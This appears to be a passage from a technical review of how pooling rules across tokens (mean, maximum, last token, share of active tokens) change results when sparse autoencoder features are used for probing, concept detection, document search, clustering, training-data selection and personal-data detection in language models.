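A made-up example shows how much the pooling rule can matter. Suppose three SAEs each have one feature for sport, and a probe may use only that feature. Every text has 100 tokens, half of the texts are about sport, and a feature equals 1 on tokens where it fires and 0 elsewhere.

- The steady feature fires on 40% of tokens in sport texts and 20% in others.
- The sharp feature fires on 2% of tokens in sport texts and 0.02% in others.
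- The summarising feature fires on the last token of 90% of sport texts and 10% of others. On all earlier tokens it fires 10% of the time, whatever the topic.

If tokens are independent, the best possible cutoff gives these accuracies:

| Feature | Mean | Maximum | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 99% | 50% | 60% |
| Sharp | 92% | 92% | 51% |
| Summarising | 55% | 50% | 90% |

Each pooling rule has a different winner. The steady feature fires somewhere in practically every text, so its maximum carries no information. The sharp feature is almost never on at the last token, so last-token pooling usually misses it. The summarising feature fires about ten times in each text, but only one of those firings is useful, and it barely affects the mean.

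Real SAEs contain all three kinds of feature, and a probe can choose among thousands, so the differences should be much smaller in practice. But training methods can change the proportions of each kind. In feature absorption, for example, a general feature stops firing on tokens where a more specific one fires. Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that fires on all but an arbitrary 5% of such words. Missing 5% of the relevant tokens lowers a feature's mean by about 5%, which hardly affects a probe. A probe that read only the last token would miss the feature in any text ending on one of those tokens. SAEBench's mean-pooled probing score is therefore a weak test for absorption, which the suite measures separately.

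*AbsTopK* features can be negative, so if one feature represents two opposite concepts and a text contains both, the positive and negative values cancel in the mean. An ordinary SAE with a separate feature for each concept would keep both.

Mean pooling may also have influenced SAEBench's own results. Matryoshka SAEs, which train a small set of general features to reconstruct the activation on their own before a larger set fills in the details, did best on sparse probing at the usual L0 values of 40 to 200. When the probe could use only one feature, the best scores overall came from wide ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200, even though ReLU SAEs did worse than other types on five of the eight metrics. General features, and features of an SAE with a high L0, tend to fire on more tokens, and mean pooling favours such features. That pooling affected these results is only a guess, since Karvonen and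 colleagues published no ranking under another rule. They warn that sparse-probing scores fall in a narrow range and barely separate the SAEs. Even a small effect of pooling could therefore reorder them.

### The same SAEs under two rules

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* comes closest to a direct test, because it scores the same SAEs with both mean-pooling and last-token reading. In many language models, a few tokens have enormous activations that point in nearly the same direction, so this direction accounts for 70% to 99.9% of all variance in the middle layers. A standard TopK SAE uses dozens of features to reconstruct it, and those features differ between training runs. The paper's remedy, "bypass", removes the direction before training the SAE and adds it back to the reconstruction.

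To see whether bypass changes how well features classify texts, the paper trained probes on film-review sentiment, news topics, product-review sentiment and emotions. It used five standard and five bypass SAEs for each language model. The table gives the accuracy of probes with 20 features, averaged over the four tasks, and the lead of the bypass SAEs in percentage points:

| Model | Standard SAE, mean | Standard SAE, last token | Bypass lead, mean | Bypass lead, last token |
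|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 75.1% | 63.5% | −0.32 | +0.26 |
| Pythia 160M | 73.7% | 55.9% | +0.50 | +5.86 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 78.8% | 65.1% | +0.95 | −0.27 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 79.0% | 66.4% | +0.32 | +0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 71.2% | −0.17 | −0.52 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.9% | 67.7% | +0.38 | +2.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5% | 71.5% | +0.26 | −0.49 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.8% | 69.1% | +0.26 | −0.29 |

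Switching between mean-pooling and the last token changes which SAE scores higher in four of the eight models (GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B and both Gemma models). But every difference in those four models is below one point, and only Pythia 1.4B's lead under mean-pooling is clearly distinguishable from zero, with a 95% interval of 0.54 to 1.36. The paper gives no intervals for the last token. With mean-pooling throughout, going from 20 features to one also changes which SAE scores higher in five of the eight models. Most of these reversals are probably noise between two kinds of SAE that classify about equally well.

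The result for Pythia 160M is harder to dismiss. Bypass hardly seems to matter for classification when features are averaged across tokens, but it adds almost six points when only the last token is read. Massive activations may explain the difference. On a token with a massive activation, a standard SAE can use about 63 of its 64 active features on the dominant direction, leaving almost none to represent the content. If that token comes last, last-token reading loses nearly all the content, while an average over 64 tokens loses little.

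Results from the other models partly support this explanation. In GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, the massive activations occur mostly at the first position, so they should not affect the last token, and the differences in these two models are small. In Qwen 2.5 7B, they also occur later in the text, and bypass gains 2.18 points. But they also occur later in Pythia 1.4B, where bypass gains nothing.

The pooling rule has a much larger effect than the choice of SAE. For standard SAEs, the mean beats the last token by 8 to 18 points, even though the last token can draw on inputs twice as long. Kantamneni and colleagues found the opposite. Sentiment and topic are spread over a text, which favours the mean. Truncation may add to its advantage, because when it cuts off the end of a long review, the "last token" is an arbitrary word in the middle of a sentence.

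### Features against raw activations on the benchmark's terms

The same paper also probed raw activations averaged over the first 64 tokens. This allows a comparison between mean-pooled activations and mean-pooled SAE features, which Kantamneni and colleagues' table lacks. Raw activations beat 100 features from a standard SAE on all eight models, by 1.0 to 4.2 points. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the scores were 86.4% and 83.3%. The raw-activation probe could use every dimension, so some of the gap may come from the limit of 100 features. But a difference in pooling can't explain the gap, whereas it could in Gallifant and colleagues' study.

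Barin-Pacela and colleagues used SAEBench's eight datasets to compare SAEs with sparse coding, the separate search for each input described earlier. They also probed raw activations. These are their accuracies for Gemma 2 2B, in percent:

| Dataset | Sparse coding | TopK SAE | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, set 1 | 96.96 | 95.71 | 96.86 |
| Biographies, set 2 | 95.53 | 93.55 | 95.28 |
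| Biographies, set 3 | 93.47 | 92.21 | 93.11 |
| Amazon, product type | 91.89 | 89.65 | 91.55 |
| Amazon, sentiment | 96.97 | 95.45 | 96.80 |
| GitHub code | 96.71 | 96.33 | 96.83 |
| AG News | 94.93 | 94.62 | 94.55 |
| Europarl | 99.87 | 99.50 | 99.94 |
| Average | 95.79 | 94.63 | 95.62 |

The paper's claim in its summary that SAE features never beat raw activations is slightly too strong. On AG News they score 0.07 points higher, though with standard errors of about 0.2 that is effectively a tie. On a small model, SAE features and raw activations both score 92.21%, and sparse coding scores 92.38%. The model is listed as Gemma 2 2B in the table's caption, but the abstract and surrounding text make clear that it is Pythia 70M. On Gemma, the SAE trails raw activations by a full point.

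Sparse coding's lead over raw activations on Gemma averages only 0.17 points, and it does worse than them on code and languages. Its lead over the SAE is more convincing, at 1.16 points. It is unclear whether the lead would hold under a different pooling rule. The paper's main text describes the test as Kantamneni and colleagues' task from SAEBench, but their protocol and SAEBench's pool differently, and the text doesn't specify which rule the paper used.

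### A dictionary that nobody trained

A probe can do well on many of these tasks with little more than a rough record of which words a text contains, so a good score may be weak evidence of an SAE's quality. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests with Pythia 1B, probes on raw activations reached 94% accuracy with the trained model and 84% with a copy whose weights were still random. The random copy has learned nothing about professions or programming languages, but different words still produce different activations in it, so averaging the activations over a text keeps a rough record of its words.

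Features from SAEs trained on the random model did much worse, about as badly as individual raw dimensions or worse. A probe limited to a few features is therefore a stricter test than one that uses them all.

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, built a set of features without training anything. They started from the matrix that Gemma 3 4B uses to turn its final activation into a score for each possible next token. Tokens with related meanings tend to have positive and negative numbers in the same places in this matrix, so the researchers grouped the tokens into 16,000 "concepts", each with a pattern of expected signs. A concept's value at a token is the share of those signs that the raw activation matches.

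They compared these concepts with a trained SAE of 16,384 features, averaging both over the tokens of each text. Three of the four datasets came from SAEBench. They count the fourth, DBpedia, as part of the suite too, although Karvonen and colleagues don't list it.

| Features in the probe | Trained SAE | Untrained concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.837 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.880 |
| 5 | 0.940 | 0.921 |
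| 10 | 0.947 | 0.936 |
| 20 | 0.949 | 0.945 |
| 50 | 0.944 | 0.946 |

The trained SAE is clearly better when the probe can use only a few features, but its lead is gone at 50. Nalagatla and colleagues' explanation is that an SAE may have a single feature that identifies a sports article, while their concepts detect kinds of token, such as team names, so a probe must add up many of them to recognise the article. SAEBench's protocol adds in two stages, first averaging each feature across tokens and then combining the features in the probe.

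Max-pooling would probably suit the untrained concepts much less. Unlike an SAE feature, a concept is almost never at zero, because an unrelated token matches about half of its signs by chance. For a typical concept with 41 signs, the best chance match among 128 independent tokens would be about 70%, so the maximum would be high even in texts without the concept. With mean-pooling, the chance matches average out to about 50%. Nalagatla and colleagues showed that a trained SAE adds little at 50 features, but they tested only mean-pooling.

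The result has other limits. At layer 5, the earliest of the four layers tested, the trained SAE still led by 0.032 at 50 features. The size of the lead also depends on how one computes the average activation that is subtracted before reading the signs. On two of the datasets, taking that average from running text instead of isolated tokens cut the SAE's single-feature lead from 0.059 to 0.018. This drop of 0.041 is larger than many of the differences that researchers use benchmarks to detect.

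### SAEs whose features stay on

In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) designed SAEs whose features stay steady from one token to the next. They argue that a passage's meaning changes slowly while its grammar changes quickly, but standard training treats each token as unrelated to its neighbours. As a result, many features in standard SAEs respond to things like the word "the" or the end of a sentence.

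They reserve 20% of the features for meaning and train them with an additional loss. Let $z_t^{(i)}$ be the values of these features at token $t$ of text $i$, let $s$ be the cosine similarity between two vectors, and let $N$ be the number of token pairs in a batch. The main term is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{\,s(z_t^{(i)},\,z_{t-1}^{(i)})}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\,s(z_t^{(i)},\,z_{t-1}^{(j)})}}$$

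and a matching term swaps the roles of the two tokens. The loss is low when a token's features resemble those of the token just before it and differ from those of tokens in other texts. Without the comparison to other texts, the SAE could satisfy the loss by giving every token the same features. The remaining 80% of the features have no such constraint and are free to follow the grammar.

For the probing test, Bhalla and colleagues labelled individual tokens in exam questions from the MMLU benchmark by the question's subject, by which question they came from, and by part of speech. They trained probes on 1, 5, 10, 20 and all features from temporal, Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs. The temporal SAEs recovered the subject and the question more reliably than the other two. In a visual comparison, the temporal SAEs' features reserved for meaning clustered tokens by subject and by question, while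 the Matryoshka features grouped them mainly by part of speech.

In this test, a probe labels each token separately, without pooling, which favours steady features even more than mean-pooling would. To recognise a genetics question from the word "the", the probe needs a genetics feature that is still active at "the". A standard SAE may have an excellent genetics feature that fires only on "chromosome", and a probe relying on it would fail on every other token of the question. With max-pooling over the whole question, that single firing would be enough to identify the topic.

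Temporal SAEs may therefore have a smaller advantage in classifying whole texts than the token-level results suggest. If a feature had the same value at every token, pooling by last token, mean or maximum would give the same number. A simple test would be to score temporal and standard SAEs on the same questions under all three rules. If the temporal SAEs lead by a wide margin at the last token but by little or nothing under the maximum, the new loss has mostly spread information across tokens that a probe could already get by pooling. If they lead under every rule, their features capture better concepts.

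## Which rule works when features detect, search or select texts directly?

In the experiments so far, a trained probe classified texts from their pooled features. Some other uses of SAEs involve little or no probe training. One pooled feature can detect a concept, a vector of pooled features can describe a document for search or clustering, and a few pooled features can rank texts for inclusion in a training set. The pooling rule matters more in these cases because there are few or no learned weights to compensate for a bad rule.

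### One feature as a detector

Stanford NLP's *AxBench* tests concept detection in texts and steering, which means changing a model's internal values so that it writes about a concept. A language model writes the labelled texts, and many of the concepts come from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope features. For detection, the benchmark scores each text by the feature's highest value across its tokens and measures AUC.

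SAE features did much worse at detection than a simple baseline that uses the difference between the average activations of texts with and without the concept. This is surprising because each concept came from the description of the feature being tested. The descriptions seem to be mostly responsible. Choosing the feature that best separated labelled examples instead closed most of the detection gap, even though the pooling rule was still the maximum.

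Picking features with labelled examples instead of by description did not improve steering. On Stanford NLP's leaderboard, where scores run from 0 to 2, features picked with labelled examples average 0.157 and features picked by description average 0.165. A later filter that keeps only features likely to steer well did help. It raised the score from 0.191 to 0.546 on one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.140 to 0.470 on another. A feature that detects a concept well may steer badly, so these gains don't show that filtered features are better detectors.

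The benchmark also has a harder detection setting with 100 negative texts for every positive one, which is closer to how rare most concepts are in practice. If a detector flags 90% of the positive texts and 1% of the negative ones, it flags an average of 0.9 positive texts for every negative text it flags. Fewer than half of the flagged texts are then positive, even though the detector's AUC can be close to 1.

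### Counting the tokens on which a feature fires

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, chose features with a different pooling rule. They wanted to label the features of Gemma Scope SAEs from data instead of asking a language model to describe them. Their texts were posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, and their labels were the tags that users had given the posts, such as "baseball". For each feature they computed the share of tokens on which it fires:

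$$F_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[f_{t,i} > 0]$$

The feature predicts the tag if $F_i$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, which is the best of 19 values from 0.05 to 0.95 for each pair of feature and tag.

Requiring a feature to fire on more than 5% of a post's tokens has the opposite strengths and weaknesses to taking the maximum. A feature that misfires on one token in a thousand will practically never reach 5% in a long post, so extra length doesn't lead to more false detections. But the feature has to fire on more than 25 tokens in a 500-token post, so one that fires only on the word "pitcher" would miss most posts about baseball. The rule therefore favours features that keep firing for as long as the topic continues, which suits tags because a tag describes a whole discussion.

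To compare features across tags, Jørgensen and Hansen used a version of F1 that adjusts for how common a tag is. If the tag occurs in a share $\pi$ of the posts, the score is

$$\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}\,FP + FN}$$

where $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ count the true positives, false positives and false negatives. The fraction rescales the false positives to what they would be if the tag occurred in a share $\pi_0$ of posts, which they set to 0.001. Take a tag on 100 of 10,000 posts, and a feature that finds 80 of them and wrongly flags 10 others. Its ordinary F1 is 0.84. In the adjusted score each false positive counts about ten times, and the result is 0.57. With such a low $\pi_0$, a feature that misses some posts does better than one that raises false alarms.

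They then kept the 50 best pairs that also passed a version of the steering filter and tested them by steering. The features steered almost as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, though prompting still worked better. This partly contradicts the benchmark's conclusion about SAEs as steering tools. The result is only indirect evidence about pooling, because they didn't compare the share of active tokens with the maximum or the mean, or measure how well the chosen features detect tags in new posts.

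### What a threshold on the maximum needs

A logistic regression on one feature, with weight $w$ and offset $b$, predicts "yes" when the feature exceeds $-b/w$, so training sets the cutoff. Someone who uses a feature's maximum directly to flag texts has to choose the cutoff another way, and zero is rarely a good choice.

The cutoff has to be set on each feature's own scale. If one feature reaches 6 on real mentions and 1 on misfires, and another reaches 40 on real mentions and 15 on misfires, a cutoff of 3 works for the first but flags every misfire of the second.

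The cutoff also has to fit the length of the texts. Suppose a feature's value on irrelevant tokens follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. To keep false alarms at 1%, the cutoff for the maximum must be about $\ln(100\,T)$, which is 6.9 for 10 tokens, 9.2 for 100 and 11.5 for 1,000. If someone sets the cutoff on 10-token texts and applies it to 1,000-token texts, the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 63%. Training a probe solves this only partly, because the probe learns one cutoff for the mix of lengths in its training data, and that cutoff will be wrong for much longer or shorter texts.

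A probe with several features can also use evidence against a concept. A feature for bats may fire on both the animal and the sports equipment, and a probe for the equipment could tell them apart better with a negative weight on a feature for caves. A threshold on the bat feature alone can't separate the two meanings. It also can't discount a marker or a fixed instruction that makes the feature fire in every text, so whoever sets up the detector has to exclude those tokens by hand.

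Setting a cutoff takes far fewer labels than training a probe on thousands of features. Results from Hazenoot and colleagues give some idea of how well a fitted cutoff works on new text, though their score was computed from raw activations. They chose the cutoff on 500 validation sentences and applied it unchanged to 500 test sentences. Choosing the best cutoff on the test sentences would have raised accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points on average, but F1 by 0.25 in the worst case.

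Their results also include a score with an unfitted cutoff. They asked each model whether a sentence was about the topic, and counted the answer as "yes" if the model gave "yes" a higher probability than "no". For Llama 3.1 8B on environmental sentences, this method ranked the sentences slightly better than the fitted score (AUC 0.969 versus 0.962) but classified fewer of them correctly (86.4% versus 89.4%). A good score with a badly placed cutoff would produce this pattern, though the margins of error are about as large as the differences.

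### Max-pooled features as a description of a document

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used pooled features to explore collections of text. They fed each document to Llama 3.3 70B, encoded layer 50 with an existing SAE of 65,536 features, and took each feature's maximum over the tokens. This produces an embedding, a vector that represents the document, and nearly every dimension has a short description such as "mentions of dogs". The documents can come from people or from any other model because Llama only reads them.

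An ordinary text embedding, such as OpenAI's, also turns a document into a vector, but its dimensions have no names. It can show that two documents are similar, but not in what way. Jiang and colleagues tested whether named dimensions help with four tasks.

**Comparing two collections.** Researchers counted the share of documents in each collection in which each feature is present, then looked for the largest differences. They tested this on collections with a known difference, such as film genre or tone. A judge model compared the top five features with the right answer, giving 1 for a match and 0.5 for a related idea. The features scored 0.75 on films and 0.80 on tones. GPT-5, asked to describe the difference in a sentence, scored 0.90 and 0.78, so the features had no clear advantage in accuracy. In larger comparisons of chatbots' answers, the features revealed bigger differences than methods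 based only on language models, which cost two to eight times as much. For example, Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities 20 percentage points more often than nine other models.

If one active token is enough to count a feature as present, longer texts will contain more false detections. Suppose a feature misfires on one token in a thousand, and one chatbot writes answers of 200 tokens while another writes 600. The feature will be present in 18% of the short answers and 45% of the long ones, a gap of 27 points with no difference in content. Requiring two active tokens would help. Jiang and colleagues say in the main text that a feature must fire on more than one token to count as present, but in the appendix a single token is enough. They also guard against false findings by having a language model check each proposed difference against the answers.

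**Finding features that occur together.** For every pair of features, they computed

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln\frac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\ln p(i,j)}$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of documents containing feature $i$ and $p(i,j)$ the share containing both. The value is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they always occur together. To test this, they hid ten texts with an odd combination, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The features found the hidden combinations, while a language model that read the texts found them only in some of ten shuffled orders.

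Misfires could easily have ruined the test. If two features occur in exactly the ten planted texts, their NPMI is 1. If each also misfires in a random 10% of the other documents, their NPMI falls to 0.13. The features that Jiang and colleagues recovered must have misfired much less often than 10% of the time. Pooling also discards position, so a high NPMI means only that the two features tend to fire in the same documents, perhaps hundreds of tokens apart.

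The method also found a flaw in a sample of 10,000 examples used to train a model called Tulu 3. Features for mathematics and lists in the prompts co-occurred with a feature for "hope" in the answers, many of which contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tulu 3 had learned to say this, even in response to some coding questions. The language-model baseline had missed the pattern.

**Clustering.** Here they binarised the vectors and measured the similarity of two documents by the number of features they share, divided by the number that at least one of them has. To group 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems by style of reasoning, they kept only the 500 features whose descriptions best matched "step by step reasoning". A judge model then assigned each solution to a cluster from the clusters' descriptions alone. These are the shares it put back in the right cluster:

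| Vectors | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | What the clusters reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embedding | 42% | 94% | 98% | Subject of the problem |
| Embedding told to focus on reasoning style | 52% | 98% | 88% | Subject of the problem |
| Selected SAE features | 75% | 55% | 73% | Way of writing the solution |

The SAE clusters are less distinct on average, but only they group the problems in the way requested. Clusters from ordinary embeddings still split the problems into money, time and counting, even with instructions to group them differently. However, the similarity measure penalizes differences in text length. If a long text has all 200 features of a short one plus 800 more, their similarity is only 0.2.

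**Search.** To answer queries such as "model stuck in repetitive loop", Jiang and colleagues found features with matching descriptions and ranked documents by a weighted sum of those features' maximum activations. Across six collections of 10,000 texts each, this method generally matched or beat ordinary embeddings and keyword search at finding texts with a given property. For the loop query, an embedding returned a text about a failing memory, while the features returned a text that repeated itself. The features did best on chats, reasoning traces and the Pile, a general collection of text. Combining them with the strongest embedding method worked better than any method alone.

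The comparison somewhat favours the features. The researchers chose the settings that worked best on average over the same six collections, which they couldn't do for embeddings without adjustable settings. They also compared the SAE with other companies' embeddings but not with pooled raw activations from Llama 3.3 70B, so the large reader model may account for some of the SAE's performance.

None of this establishes that the maximum is the right rule. Jiang and colleagues didn't report trying another rule, and they list the choice of aggregation as something others could improve. Clavié and colleagues found the sum slightly better for ranking documents by topic. Perhaps the best rule depends on the query, since a single strong activation is enough to show that a text contains an apology, but a formal tone should show up throughout.

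### Pooling before the autoencoder

Another way to get a readable document vector is to train the SAE on ordinary text embeddings, which have already merged the tokens. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) does this with the embeddings of a search model, and *Xetrieval* (2026) with embeddings of both queries and documents. In *Xetrieval*, a TopK SAE allows each text at most $k$ active features, and a language model then describes each feature from the texts that activate it most.

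Applying an SAE to whole-document embeddings avoids several of the problems above. A document of 2,000 tokens can have no more active features than one of 20, and there are no token-level misfires to accumulate. But the SAE receives only the information the embedding kept. If the embedding lost a brief mention in a long document, no feature can recover it, and a feature can't be traced to the word that activated it. Max-pooled features are therefore better for finding odd details, while features of whole-document embeddings are better for explaining why a search engine rates two texts as similar.

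### Selecting training data with the last token or the mean

Swift and Psounis used pooled features to pick examples for instruction tuning, which trains a language model on requests paired with good answers. *Follow the Features* (2026) describes the method. It first ranks the features of a Gemma 3 12B SAE over the whole dataset by

$$\frac{\mu_j\,\lVert w_j\rVert}{H_j}$$

where $\mu_j$ is the feature's mean value, $\lVert w_j\rVert$ the length of its decoder direction, and $H_j$ the entropy of its values when it fires, a measure of how much they vary. It keeps the top features, swaps some for random ones to add variety, and scores each example by the average of the five that result. The 100 examples with the highest scores become the training set.

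The standard version reads the five features at the last token, because only that token can draw on the whole example. Swift and Psounis compared this with averaging over all tokens, using the selected examples to train SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. The results are averages over three training runs:

| How the 100 examples were chosen | AlpacaEval | Leaderboard | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
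| At random | 1.45 | 31.50 | 2.77 |
| Features, mean over tokens | 1.96 | 31.46 | 3.68 |
| Features, last token | 2.24 | 31.50 | 4.18 |

AlpacaEval is the percentage of prompts on which a judge model rates the trained model's answer above one from GPT-4. The Leaderboard figure is an average over six standard benchmarks. The combined score is the harmonic mean of these two numbers, $2ab/(a+b)$, which is low unless both are high.

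The combined score depends almost entirely on the AlpacaEval score, because it is much smaller than the Leaderboard score. Near these values, one more point on AlpacaEval adds about 1.7 to the combined score, and one more point on the Leaderboard adds less than 0.01. The gap of 0.50 between the two pooling rules comes from a gap of 0.28 points on AlpacaEval. Swift and Psounis used 300 prompts, so 0.28 points is less than one prompt per run.

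Chance could easily produce a difference of this size. In an earlier test with a single run, the last-token version scored 2.93 on AlpacaEval, compared with an average of 2.24 over three runs, so individual runs differ by more than the pooling rules do. Removing either the entropy term or the step that swaps in random features gave the same scores as switching to the mean (1.96 on AlpacaEval and 3.68 combined). The method's advantage over random selection nearly vanished with 1,000 examples (2.87 compared with 2.82), and random selection did better with 10,000.

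Even the last-token version relies partly on the mean, since $\mu_j$ averages each feature over every token in the dataset. The pooling rules differ only in how they score examples on features already selected using the mean. Three of the top four features are described as responding to possessive endings or to numbers and quotation marks, and the fourth has no description. Whether such a feature fires on the last token may have little to do with the quality of an example. Swift and Psounis also mention, as an argument for the mean, that instruction tuning trains on every token and not only the last.

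### When the label belongs to a token

All these methods pool features across tokens because they produce a result for the whole text. Goodfire's personal data detector for Rakuten labels individual tokens instead, so it doesn't need to pool features and can use the fact that two features fire on the same token.

Goodfire's scoring does use pooling, but only over a few tokens. An address counted as an exact match if the predicted tokens started and ended where the true ones did, and as a partial match if the detector flagged at least half of the true tokens. The partial-match rule is a mean over binary predictions with a cutoff of 0.5. An address has perhaps a dozen tokens, so averaging can't dilute a brief signal much.

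The detector processes messages in 128-token pieces that overlap by 32 tokens, so any item of up to 32 tokens appears whole in at least one piece. Splitting the text this way also limits the effect of length on activations, which tend to be larger in long inputs and can cause errors in a probe trained on short ones.

If Rakuten wanted to block whole messages, it would have to pool its token predictions. Blocking a message when any token looks like personal data means taking the maximum of those predictions, so longer messages would be more likely to trigger a false alarm. Masking only the flagged words avoids this problem because each false alarm hides only one word, regardless of the message's length.

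Detectors trained on synthetic data generalized better to real messages when they used SAE features rather than raw activations. The SAE probe reached an F1 of 96%, compared with 51% for asking the same Llama model directly. But a smaller model fine-tuned for the task equalled the SAE probe on exact matches and beat it on partial ones.

Goodfire suggests that its results may differ from the negative results of Kantamneni et al. and Smith et al. partly because it worked token by token, while they classified whole prompts. That can't be the full explanation, because Kantamneni et al.'s main experiments read a single token and didn't pool either. Goodfire's experiments also involved Japanese text, a larger shift between training and real data, and an SAE with fewer features relative to the size of the activations. On English text alone, the SAE probe no longer outperformed raw activations.
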